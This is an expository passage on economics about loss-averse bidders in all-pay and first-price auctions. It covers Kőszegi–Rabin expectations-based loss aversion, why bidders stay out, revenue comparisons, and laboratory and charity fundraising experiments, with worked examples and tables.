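Bidders who measure losses against their expectations, as in the model of Kőszegi and Rabin, dislike missing an item they had hoped to win. If this disappointment is strong enough, bidders with low values stay out of the all-pay auction. Whether the all-pay or first-price auction raises more money depends on how bidders judge the item and the payment, either separately or as a single profit.

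### A lottery judged against itself

In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, someone who expected a gamble between $0 and $100 and receives $50 feels a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100, each weighted by the probability of that outcome.

Suppose a free lottery ticket has a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100. Suppose also that gains count as much as money itself (η = 1) and losses count twice as much as gains (λ = 2).

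- If she wins, she compares the prize with the 70 per cent chance of getting nothing, which is a gain of 70.
- If she loses, she compares nothing with the 30 per cent chance of 100. This is a loss of 30, which counts as 60.

These feelings average 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 60 = −21, so the ticket is worth 30 − 21 = 9 to her. The formula from the opening section, v·[P − θP(1 − P)], gives the same value with θ = η(λ − 1) = 1.

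With θ = 1, a ticket with a 10 per cent chance is worth 1. With θ = 2, it is worth 10 − 18 = −8, so she would refuse it even if it were free. When θ is above 1, any chance below (θ − 1)/θ has a negative value, so at θ = 2 she would refuse any chance below one half. When θ is 1 or less, no chance of a prize has a negative value.

### Contests in which a little effort is worse than none

Ryvkin and Wu study how this affects an all-pay contest. Several identical contestants compete for prizes that add up to 1, and the one who makes the most effort gets the largest prize. Each first decides whether to enter, and staying out is worth zero. Contestants choose their effort partly at random, but their expectations adjust to the effort they end up making, so they are uncertain only about their rank.

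If θ is at most 1, there is a single symmetric equilibrium, and it resembles the one for risk-neutral bidders. Every bidder enters, and spending ranges continuously from zero to the difference between the top and bottom prizes. Spending falls as θ rises. With two bidders and one prize, each spends 0.5 on average at θ = 0 and 0.333 at θ = 1.

This pattern cannot hold when θ is above 1. Someone who made a small effort would have a small chance of winning the prize, and that chance would have negative value to her even before counting the effort.

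One alternative is that some people stay out. Suppose again that two people compete for one prize, with θ = 2. If each stays out half the time, an entrant who spends nothing wins half the time, and a one-half chance of winning is worth exactly zero to her. Spending more raises her chance above one half, and the added value exactly offsets the added spending. Each is therefore willing to stay out or to enter and spend any amount between 0 and 1. Each spends 0.208 on average, counting zero when she stays out.

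Contestants may also cluster at the same effort. Suppose the prizes are 0.8 and 0.2, with θ still 2. In one equilibrium, both contestants enter and each makes no effort a third of the time. If ties are broken at random, a contestant who makes no effort has a one in six chance of the top prize. A tiny effort would double that to one in three. In an ordinary all-pay auction, she would therefore make the tiny effort, and the cluster could not last. Here, the higher chance also brings more disappointment, so she values both options at 0.133.

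Ryvkin and Wu show that there may also be gaps, meaning levels of effort that nobody chooses, and several equilibria for the same prizes. A gap can last if people cluster just above it, because anyone in the cluster who cut her effort would fall behind all the others there.

### The best prizes do not bring everyone in

Ryvkin and Wu then ask which prizes an organiser should offer if she knows little about how costly effort is. She knows that each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before, and she knows a lower limit on how productive people are overall. She chooses the prizes that guarantee the most effort under the least favourable costs. If there are several equilibria, she judges the prizes by the one with the most effort.

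The best prizes are equal for everyone except the person who comes last. If θ is at most 1, that person gets nothing. Above 1, the last prize is positive and grows with θ. Their formulas give these figures for two contestants:

| θ | Top prize | Bottom prize | Chance that each enters | Average spending of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 75% | 0.225 |
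| 4 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 62.5% | 0.153 |

At θ = 2, giving the loser a prize of 0.1 raises the chance of entry from 50 to 75 per cent and average spending from 0.208 to 0.225. With prizes of 0.8 and 0.2, everyone enters, but average spending in the equilibrium with the cluster is only 0.163 because the two prizes are closer together. Ryvkin and Wu conclude that a manager who wants effort should not try to maximise entry, and that low entry does not prove the prizes are badly chosen.

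### A payment that comes as no surprise

Expectations can also favour the all-pay auction. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who can pay $55 to insure against a 50 per cent chance of having to pay $100. If she expected to buy the insurance, the $55 is not a loss to her. Going without it would mean a gain of $55 or a loss of $45 compared with what she expected. If losses count twice as much as gains, she prefers to insure, although the insurance costs $5 more than she would pay on average without it.

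An all-pay bid is like the insurance premium because the bidder knows exactly what she will pay, whereas a first-price bidder does not know whether she will pay. Whether this uncertainty bothers her depends on how she judges the result. If she considers the item and the money together, winning an item worth 100 for 20 is a gain of 80. If she considers them separately, it is a gain of 100 and a loss of 20 that she might have kept.

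The table shows the value of a bid of 20 with a 30 per cent chance of winning an item worth 100, as in the opening section, with θ = 0.5 for both the item and money.

| | Item and money together | Item and money separately |
|---|---|---|
| All-pay | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First-price | 15.6 | 11.4 |

The all-pay figures are equal because only the item is uncertain. In the first-price auction the payment is uncertain too, so separate judging adds a penalty of 2.1 for the payment and raises the penalty for the item from 8.4 to 10.5.

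### Which auction raises more

In *Auction Design with Loss Averse Bidders*, Eisenhuth (2010) studies auctions in which bidders judge the item and money separately. The bidders are equally loss-averse, and their private values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

Eisenhuth's argument extends revenue equivalence. A bidder's expected utility depends only on how often she wins at each value, so it is the same in both auctions. The total burden of her payments, in money and in disappointment about money, is therefore the same too, so disappointment about money reduces what the seller can collect. The all-pay auction causes none, so it raises more than the first-price auction. He proves that every revenue-maximising way of selling the item makes each bidder's payment certain once she knows her value, and that an all-pay auction with a minimum bid is one of them.

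*Reference-dependent mechanism design* (2018) finds that a first-price auction with a minimum bid is best for the seller when bidders judge the item and the payment together. In a first-price auction, a higher bid narrows the gap between winning and losing, which softens the disappointment of losing and leads bidders to bid more. In an all-pay auction, a higher bid leaves the gap unchanged. Compared with the best minimum bid for risk-neutral bidders, the best minimum bid is at least as high when bidders judge the item and the payment separately, and no higher when they judge them together.

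Eisenhuth and Ewers (2012), in *Auctions with Loss Averse Bidders*, also cover auctions in which losers pay a fixed share of their bids. As that share rises, revenue rises if bidders judge separately and falls if they judge together. If they feel losses over the item but not over money, all these auctions raise the same amount. Their bidding formulas give the following revenue for two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

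| θ | All-pay | First-price, judged separately | First-price, judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.301 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.282 | 0.444 |

In this example, loss aversion changes revenue only in the first-price auction. In the all-pay auction, bidders with values below 3/4 bid less than risk-neutral bidders would and the others bid more, and the two effects on revenue cancel. With three bidders, all-pay revenue falls from 0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.4 at θ = 1.

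Eisenhuth shows that the certain payment in an all-pay auction also raises more without loss aversion, when bidders are risk-averse about money alone, so that each further unit paid hurts more than the last whether or not they win. In the model of Fibich and colleagues, by contrast, bidders are risk-averse about profit, which for the winner is the item's value minus her payment, and either auction can raise more.

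### Who stays out when values are private

When θ is at most 1, every bidder with a value above the lowest possible one makes a positive bid, and the bidder with the highest value wins. When θ is above 1, bidders in an all-pay auction stay out if their chance of having the highest value is below (θ − 1)/θ. With two bidders, uniform values and θ = 2, everyone with a value below 0.5 stays out.

If bidders judge the item and money separately, exactly the same people stay out of a first-price auction as stay out of an all-pay auction. Letting losers keep their money does not bring them back, because they fear missing the item. If bidders judge the two together, nobody needs to stay out of the first-price auction. A bidder with a low value can bid her full value and make zero profit whether she wins or loses, so she cannot be disappointed. Eisenhuth and Ewers show that such bidders do this in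 equilibrium, and that the bidder with the highest value always wins.

In the all-pay example with θ = 2, both bidders stay out a quarter of the time, leaving the item unsold, and the auction loses 12.5 per cent of the best possible average value to the winner. With θ = 10, the item goes unsold 81 per cent of the time and the loss is 73 per cent. The loss approaches 100 per cent as θ grows, so the ratio of the best possible value to the achieved value has no upper limit here either. But the bidders who stay out are those with the lowest values, whereas in Kesselheim and Kodric's three-bidder example, the bidder who stays out nearly always values the item most.

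The results about the seller's best auction are less certain here. *Reference-dependent mechanism design* notes that the usual method for finding it fails when loss aversion is very strong.

### A test with money and cups

Eisenhuth and Ewers tested the revenue predictions with 192 people at the University of Bonn, in groups of three. Half bid for money, each with an endowment of 700 points, worth €7, and values drawn at random between 0 and 300 points. The other half bid for a cup that can be written on with chalk.

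| | First-price revenue | All-pay revenue | Zero bids, first-price | Zero bids, all-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 170 | 152 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| Cup | 263 | 150 | 8.3% | 39.6% |

When the prize is money, bidders have only money to judge, so the theory predicts more revenue from the first-price auction. With the cup, bidders could have judged the cup and their payment separately, which would favour the all-pay auction, but the first-price auction raised far more. Eisenhuth and Grunewald (2020) conclude in *Auctions with loss‐averse bidders*, the published version of the study, that people judged the prize and the payment together in both settings.

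The evidence against separate judging is stronger than the evidence for expectations. A loss penalty measured from zero also predicts higher revenue from the first-price auction. The difference for money is fairly small, and its two-sided p-value is 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the cup.

Eisenhuth and Ewers estimate θ at 0.42 from the bids for money, with a standard error of 0.16. Their formulas then predict average revenues of about 159 and 137 points, whereas risk-neutral bidders would produce 150 in both auctions. The predicted difference of 22 is close to the observed 18, though people bid more than predicted in both auctions.

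An estimated θ of 0.42 does not explain the zero bids, because nobody should stay out when θ is below 1. People with low values may have bid zero because it made little difference to their earnings. A bidder with a value in the lowest 28 per cent should have bid less than three points, or three cents, so she lost almost nothing by bidding zero.

Experiments on gambles suggest a higher θ. A person who expected no change feels a unit gained as 1 + η and a unit lost as 1 + ηλ, so the measured ratio of loss to gain is 1 + θ/(1 + η). Brown and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.955, which implies that θ is above 1 unless η is below about 0.05. The two kinds of evidence therefore conflict on whether typical bidders would stay out.

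### What has to count as a loss

All these results assume that a bidder's expectations have adjusted to her bid by the time she learns the outcome. Kőszegi and Rabin use this assumption for decisions made long before the outcome. Eisenhuth defends it for auctions, arguing that time passes between the bid and the outcome and that bidders cannot form useful expectations before inspecting the item.

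A bidder who enters an auction on the spur of the moment may still expect to go home with her money and no item. If she judges the item and money together, she has exactly the kinked utility measured from zero, with C = 1 + θ/(1 + η), which is 2 when, for example, η = 1 and λ = 3. The opt-out condition then applies to her in an all-pay auction but not in a first-price auction.

If a bidder judges the item and her payment separately, she feels any payment as a loss, even when she wins. In both auctions she bids like a risk-neutral bidder whose value is v/C. If all bidders judge this way, the two auctions raise the same revenue and neither causes anyone to stay out.

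A dislike of losses therefore keeps bidders out of the all-pay auction but not the first-price auction only if they count the payment and the item together, so that a winner who pays her full value has lost nothing.

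## What people do in laboratory and fundraising auctions

In laboratory all-pay auctions, people with low values often bid nothing, and people with high values bid more than risk-neutral bidders would. The seller usually collects more than in the risk-neutral equilibrium, and sometimes more than the item is worth to anybody. In fundraising, where people can choose not to bid, fewer people take part in an all-pay auction than in other formats, and it can raise less money.

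### Auctions with assigned values

Experimenters cannot see what an item is worth to a bidder, so in laboratory auctions they assign the values. Each participant learns a number that a computer drew at random, and the winner receives that amount in money.

At Middlebury College, 148 students bid in auctions in April 2014. Each session had 15 rounds and used one auction format. In every round, a computer formed new groups of four and gave each student a value between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. Each student also received 100 per round to cover any loss. At the end, the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round, at 15 experimental dollars to the US dollar. In eight of the 15 rounds, the students knew that the winner had a 20 per cent chance of paying and receiving nothing.

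Besides the first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions, the sessions included an English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, and a Dutch auction, in which it falls until somebody accepts it. Risk-neutral bidders would produce the same average revenue in all five.

| Format | Revenue, item certain | Revenue, 20% chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral prediction | 60 | 48 |
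| First-price | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| Dutch | 69.2 | 58.8 |
| Second-price | 65.5 | 47.3 |
| English | 60.7 | 53.1 |
| All-pay | 123.2 | 82.4 |

The all-pay auction raised about twice the predicted amount and 89 per cent more than the first-price auction. With four risk-neutral bidders, the predicted all-pay bid is 4.7 for a bidder with value 50, 31 for one with value 80 and 75 for one with value 100. Students with values in the lower half bid zero most of the time. Those in the upper half bid more than predicted 72 per cent of the time.

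In the first-price auction, students bid about 76 per cent of their value on average, close to the predicted 75 per cent. Revenue was still above the predicted 60, probably because the seller receives the highest of four bids, which tends to come from somebody who bid too much.

The risk of getting nothing cut revenue by a fifth in first-price auctions, as it would with risk-neutral bidders, and by a third in all-pay auctions. A dislike of losses could explain the larger drop, but the all-pay averages are imprecise, so the difference may be due to chance.

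An earlier experiment with six bidders per auction had similar results. In *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, Noussair and Silver (2006) found that all-pay auctions raised almost 150 per cent of the revenue predicted for risk-neutral bidders, and more than comparable first-price auctions. Only bidders with high values bid more than predicted. Many participants were bankrupt by the end of a session, although bids moved towards the equilibrium over time.

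All-pay auctions do not always raise more than auctions in which only winners pay. In *A comparison of multiple-unit all-pay and winner-pay auctions under incomplete information*, Barut, Noussair and Kovenock sold several items at once to groups of six. Three sessions used an all-pay auction of four items, three used an all-pay auction of two items, and three used a winner-pay auction of four items. Both formats raised more than the risk-neutral prediction, and they raised about the same amount. In the Bonn experiment described in the previous section, the first-price auction raised more than the all-pay auction.

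Experiments on effort contests show the same division between bidders. *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations* (2010) tested how a firm should divide prizes among workers of different ability. In theory, effort rises smoothly with ability. Total effort was consistent with the theory, but participants with low ability made little or no effort and those with high ability worked harder than predicted.

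### When bidders lose money on average

The low bids at low values and high bids at high values match what Fibich and colleagues predicted for risk-averse bidders, but the amounts bid do not. A risk-averse bidder accepts a gamble only if it earns her money on average, and she can always bid zero. In equilibrium, risk-averse bidders therefore cannot lose money on average, so their total payments cannot exceed the average value of the item to the winner. The same limit applies to models with the kinked utility, with penalties on variance or standard deviation, or with losses measured against expectations as in Ryvkin and Wu.

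For n bidders with evenly spread values, this ceiling is n/(n − 1) times the revenue predicted under risk neutrality. The table gives the ceiling and the observed all-pay revenue as percentages of that prediction.

| Experiment | Bidders per auction | Ceiling | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn, bidding for money | 3 | 150% | 101% |
| Middlebury, item certain | 4 | 133% | 205% |
| Noussair and Silver | 6 | 120% | almost 150% |

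At Middlebury, the highest of four students' values averages 80, but the four together paid 123, so each lost about 11 per round on average. They would have done better by never bidding, so no degree of dislike for risk or losses can explain this behavior in equilibrium. Either the students misjudged how their rivals would bid or they wanted something besides the money.

About a week before the auctions, the Middlebury experimenters also measured students' attitudes to risk by asking them to rate their willingness to take risks and to choose among six lotteries. Risk-averse students did not bid more in any format. In the all-pay auction, they were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to overbid for each unit of measured risk aversion. In the first-price auction, where risk aversion should in theory raise every bid, revenue was lower when the winner was more risk-averse.

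### Joy of winning

People may enjoy winning for its own sake. If winning is worth an extra w to every bidder, each bids as if her value were higher by w, and average revenue rises by w in every format. Explaining the all-pay revenue at Middlebury would take a w of 63, which is more than the average value of the item. Explaining the first-price revenue would take a w of about 5, and the English revenue less than 1. A w of 63 would also lead an all-pay bidder with value 50 to bid about 13, whereas students with values in the lower half mostly bid nothing.

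Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2007), in *Less fighting than expected*, found overbidding in all-pay auctions, as others had, but systematic underbidding in wars of attrition, where the winner pays only as much as the highest loser. Joy of winning should raise bids in both, so this is further evidence that it does not fully explain how people bid.

Bidders' reluctance to risk more than the item is worth may explain the difference. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid in a war of attrition is −v − ln(1 − v). This exceeds the bidder's value once v is above about 0.8, and a bidder with value 0.9 should be ready to pay 1.4. In the all-pay auction with the same values, the equilibrium bid never exceeds 0.5.

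### A loss penalty

The risky rounds at Middlebury allow a test of the loss penalty C, because a second-price bidder can then lose money too. She should bid the price p at which an 80 per cent chance of gaining v − p just makes up for a 20 per cent chance of losing p:

- p = 0.8·v / (0.8 + 0.2·C)

A risk-neutral bidder bids 0.8·v. With C = 2, she bids two thirds of v, and average revenue falls from 48 to 40. The second-price auction raised 47.3 (standard error 3.1), and the English auction, in which p is the best price at which to drop out, raised 53.1 (standard error 2.5). Both are clearly above 40.

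The students may not have felt such losses fully, since the experimenters had just given them the money. But in *Contests with money and time*, people bidding their own time behaved, overall, very similarly to people in an equivalent auction for money. They had to sit in the laboratory doing nothing for a set period and could bid extra minutes for the chance to leave early. Those who did not make the highest bid in their group had to stay for the extra minutes they had bid, in addition to the set period.

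Loss aversion, which the paper on dropouts and workaholics proposes, remains a plausible explanation for both. Total effort in that study was close to the prediction, so the result is consistent with the ceiling on revenue. But a penalty on losses measured from zero explains only the dropouts, because it doesn't raise anyone's bid when bidders are equal and there is one prize. Explaining the overwork too requires a further assumption, such as that people measure losses against their expectations, which raises the bids of those who are likely to win.

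### Regret, limited reasoning and learning

Bidders may bid more to avoid the regret of losing and then learning that the winning bid was below their value. The ceiling on revenue need not hold if bidders who stay out also feel this regret, because staying out is then worth less than zero to them.

*Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* describes an all-pay experiment that varies what bidders learn after the auction. This design is a good way to isolate regret, since risk aversion, loss aversion and joy of winning give no reason for bids to depend on that feedback.

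Regret could explain some of the Middlebury results. Losers of an English auction have nothing to regret, because they drop out only after the price passes their value, and revenue in the rounds without risk was as predicted. Losers of first-price and Dutch auctions can regret bidding too low, and those auctions raised 9 and 15 per cent more than predicted. But regret does not explain why the English auction raised more than predicted in the risky rounds.

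Another possibility is that people reason only a step or two ahead. In the level-k model, a level-0 bidder bids arbitrarily, a level-1 bidder chooses the best response to level-0 bidders, and so on. Rasooly (2022) tested this model with the all-pay auction because the model's predictions for that auction are very different from the equilibrium.

Suppose two bidders in an all-pay auction have values between 0 and 1, and a level-1 bidder expects her rival to bid a random amount between 0 and 1. If she bids b, she wins with probability b, so her expected gain is b·v, but she pays b whether or not she wins. She therefore does best to bid nothing. A level-2 bidder then needs to bid only a cent, and a level-3 bidder two cents. Rasooly found that actual bids were far higher than a plausible version of this level-k model predicts, and that the equilibrium predicted them clearly better. The level-k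 model could fit the data only by assuming that bidders reason through implausibly many steps.

Experience does not always reduce overbidding. In the all-pay rounds with a certain item at Middlebury, revenue exceeded the prediction for the values in each auction by an average of 173 per cent in the first half of a session and 194 per cent in the second. In the risky rounds, the average excess fell from 310 to 143 per cent. Because these figures are averages of percentages, they give heavy weight to auctions in which everyone had a low value and the predicted revenue was almost zero. In an experiment with a prize that everyone valued equally, total bids were two to three times the value of the prize in most rounds, even after several rounds of practice.

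Overbidding depends on how scarce the prizes are. Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016) varied the numbers of prizes and players in all-pay contests with known values. Raising both in proportion did not reduce overbidding, but adding prizes while keeping the number of players fixed eliminated it.

The all-pay sessions of Barut and colleagues support the same conclusion. If six bidders each want one item and their values are uniformly distributed, risk-neutral bidding gives the seller the same expected revenue from two items as from four. The bidders in the sessions paid more when there were two. In equilibrium, a bidder with a value in the middle of the range wins 81 per cent of the time with four items and 19 per cent with two. None of the explanations above accounts for the higher payments on its own, although regret and misjudged chances of winning could both matter more when most people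 lose.

### Very low and very high bids

When all bidders know that the prize is worth the same to everyone, they have to choose their bids at random, and the pattern of those bids provides another test. In one such experiment, people in groups of two or three bid ten times for a prize of 100. Very low and very high bids were both much more common than bids in the middle.

Chen and colleagues' function K(x) is the chance of winning that makes a bid of x as good as staying out. With two identical bidders, K(x) is also the probability that a bidder bids less than x, so each attitude to risk implies a particular distribution of bids. The table shows these distributions for a prize of 100. In the last three rows, the bidder values a gain at the amount raised to the power shown, and a loss in the same way but multiplied by C.

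| Attitude | Bids below 10 | Bids from 10 to 90 | Bids above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Risk-averse, U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/50) | 21% | 76% | 3% |
| Loss penalty alone, C = 2 | 18% | 77% | 5% |
| Power 0.5, C = 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Power 0.5, C = 2 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| Power 0.88, C = 2.25 | 25% | 69% | 6% |

Risk aversion and a plain loss penalty make low bids more common and high bids rarer. Two peaks require a utility that flattens for both gains and losses, so that each further unit lost hurts less than the one before. A bidder who already stands to lose 80 then minds little about risking another 10. Tversky and Kahneman included this flattening in their theory of choice under risk, but their 1992 estimates, used in the last row, produce almost no peak at the top. To produce a clear one, the flattening would have to be stronger in auctions than they found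 for gambles.

A bidder of this kind is not risk-averse over losses. She usually stays out or bids a little, but bids close to the maximum when she does compete. The ceiling on revenue no longer applies to her, because she may accept a gamble that loses money on average. Among these models, hers therefore best matches bidders who avoid small stakes and overpay on large ones, though experiments with only two bidders often find no overbidding.

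### What a zero bid means

Only a strong loss penalty would explain why laboratory bidders apparently opt out by bidding zero. At Middlebury, students with values in the lower half bid zero more than half the time, so any given rival bid zero at least a quarter of the time. All three rivals therefore bid zero in at least one round in 64 on average. A student with a value of 40 could have won those rounds with the smallest possible bid, 0.1. Even if ties at zero were broken at random, bidding 0.1 was better than bidding zero unless the loss penalty C was above about 4.7, more than twice the usual estimate.

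The money at stake was also trivial. Bidding zero instead cost such a student at least 0.4 experimental dollars on average, in a round that had a one in 15 chance of counting, and 15 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar. Some students may not have bothered to bid more. Bidding in a laboratory also takes almost no effort, and a participant who bids zero still has to sit through the session, so we can learn little from these experiments about who would take part if they had the choice.

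### Fundraising auctions

Charity auctions offer a better test of participation, because people can ignore them altogether. But a donor gains something when the charity receives money, whoever pays it. Carpenter et al. (2014) explain why this should favour all-pay formats. When only the winner pays, outbidding someone cancels their payment to the charity, whereas in an all-pay auction the charity keeps it.

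If each unit the charity receives is worth α to every bidder, an all-pay bidder's net cost is only 1 − α per unit she bids, so she divides her usual bid by 1 − α. In the example with two evenly spread values, a first-price bidder bids v/(2 − α) instead of v/2.

| Worth of a donated unit (α) | First-price revenue | All-pay revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.381 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.667 |

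This benefit also softens losses. The earlier bidder, who values the prize at 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of winning with an all-pay bid of 20, refuses to bid if C is above 1.71. If α is 0.5, losing feels like losing 10 instead of 20, and she refuses only if C is above 3.86. Charity auctions are therefore an imperfect test of whether people dislike losses, since donors should be less inclined to stay out than ordinary bidders.

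*Charity Auctions in the Experimental Lab* describes an experiment by Schram and Onderstal in which participants received assigned values and a share in the charity's gains. As theory predicts, the all-pay auction raised more than a lottery, and the lottery raised more than an auction in which only the winner paid.

Two field experiments had the opposite result. Economists from the same group as Carpenter et al. held first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions at preschool fundraisers in Vermont, where parents and other visitors could choose whether to bid. The first-price auction raised the most because participation differed between the formats. When the economists included the choice to participate in their theory, it also predicted the revenue ranking they had observed.

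Onderstal, Schram and Soetevent (2013) sent collectors door to door to about 4,500 households. Depending on its group, a household could take part in an all-pay auction, enter a lottery, give in a way the collector could see, or give anonymously. The all-pay auction raised significantly less per household than anonymous giving. Substantially fewer households took part in it than in any other scheme. Those who did gave slightly more on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

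A dislike of losing money does not explain this apparent opting out well. Someone who puts a coin in a collecting tin is certain to lose it, and the all-pay auction adds a chance of a prize to the same gift. A losing lottery ticket also costs money, yet more households entered the lottery than the auction. Onderstal and colleagues favour the explanation that competition for a prize displaces the wish to give. A household may also treat the same payment as a gift when the collector asks for a donation and as a lost bet when somebody else wins the auction. In that case losses do matter, but whether a payment counts as a loss depends on how the collector presents it.

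Bos, Gomez-Martinez and colleagues (2021) studied laboratory auctions in which bidders could impress an outside observer, as donors may hope to do. The all-pay auction raised the most when the observer learned what people had paid, but it less often gave the item to the bidder who valued it most. Barut and colleagues likewise found that an auction in which only the winners pay was more likely to give the items to those who valued them most.

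Laboratory and field experiments don't measure the welfare lost when a high-value bidder stays out because she dislikes losses. In the laboratory, the experimenter knows every participant's value and can see when someone other than the highest-value bidder wins, but participants with high values tend to bid too much rather than stay out. At fundraisers and on doorsteps, people do stay away, but researchers don't know what the prize was worth to them.

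More recent laboratory work has not directly tested Kesselheim and Kodric's example. *Round-Robin Tournaments in the Lab*, from 2025, compares all-pay auctions with lottery contests, in which losers also pay. A direct test would give one participant a high value every time and give two rivals values that are usually low but very rarely enormous. It would also need to measure each person's loss penalty separately and run a first-price auction with the same people for comparison.
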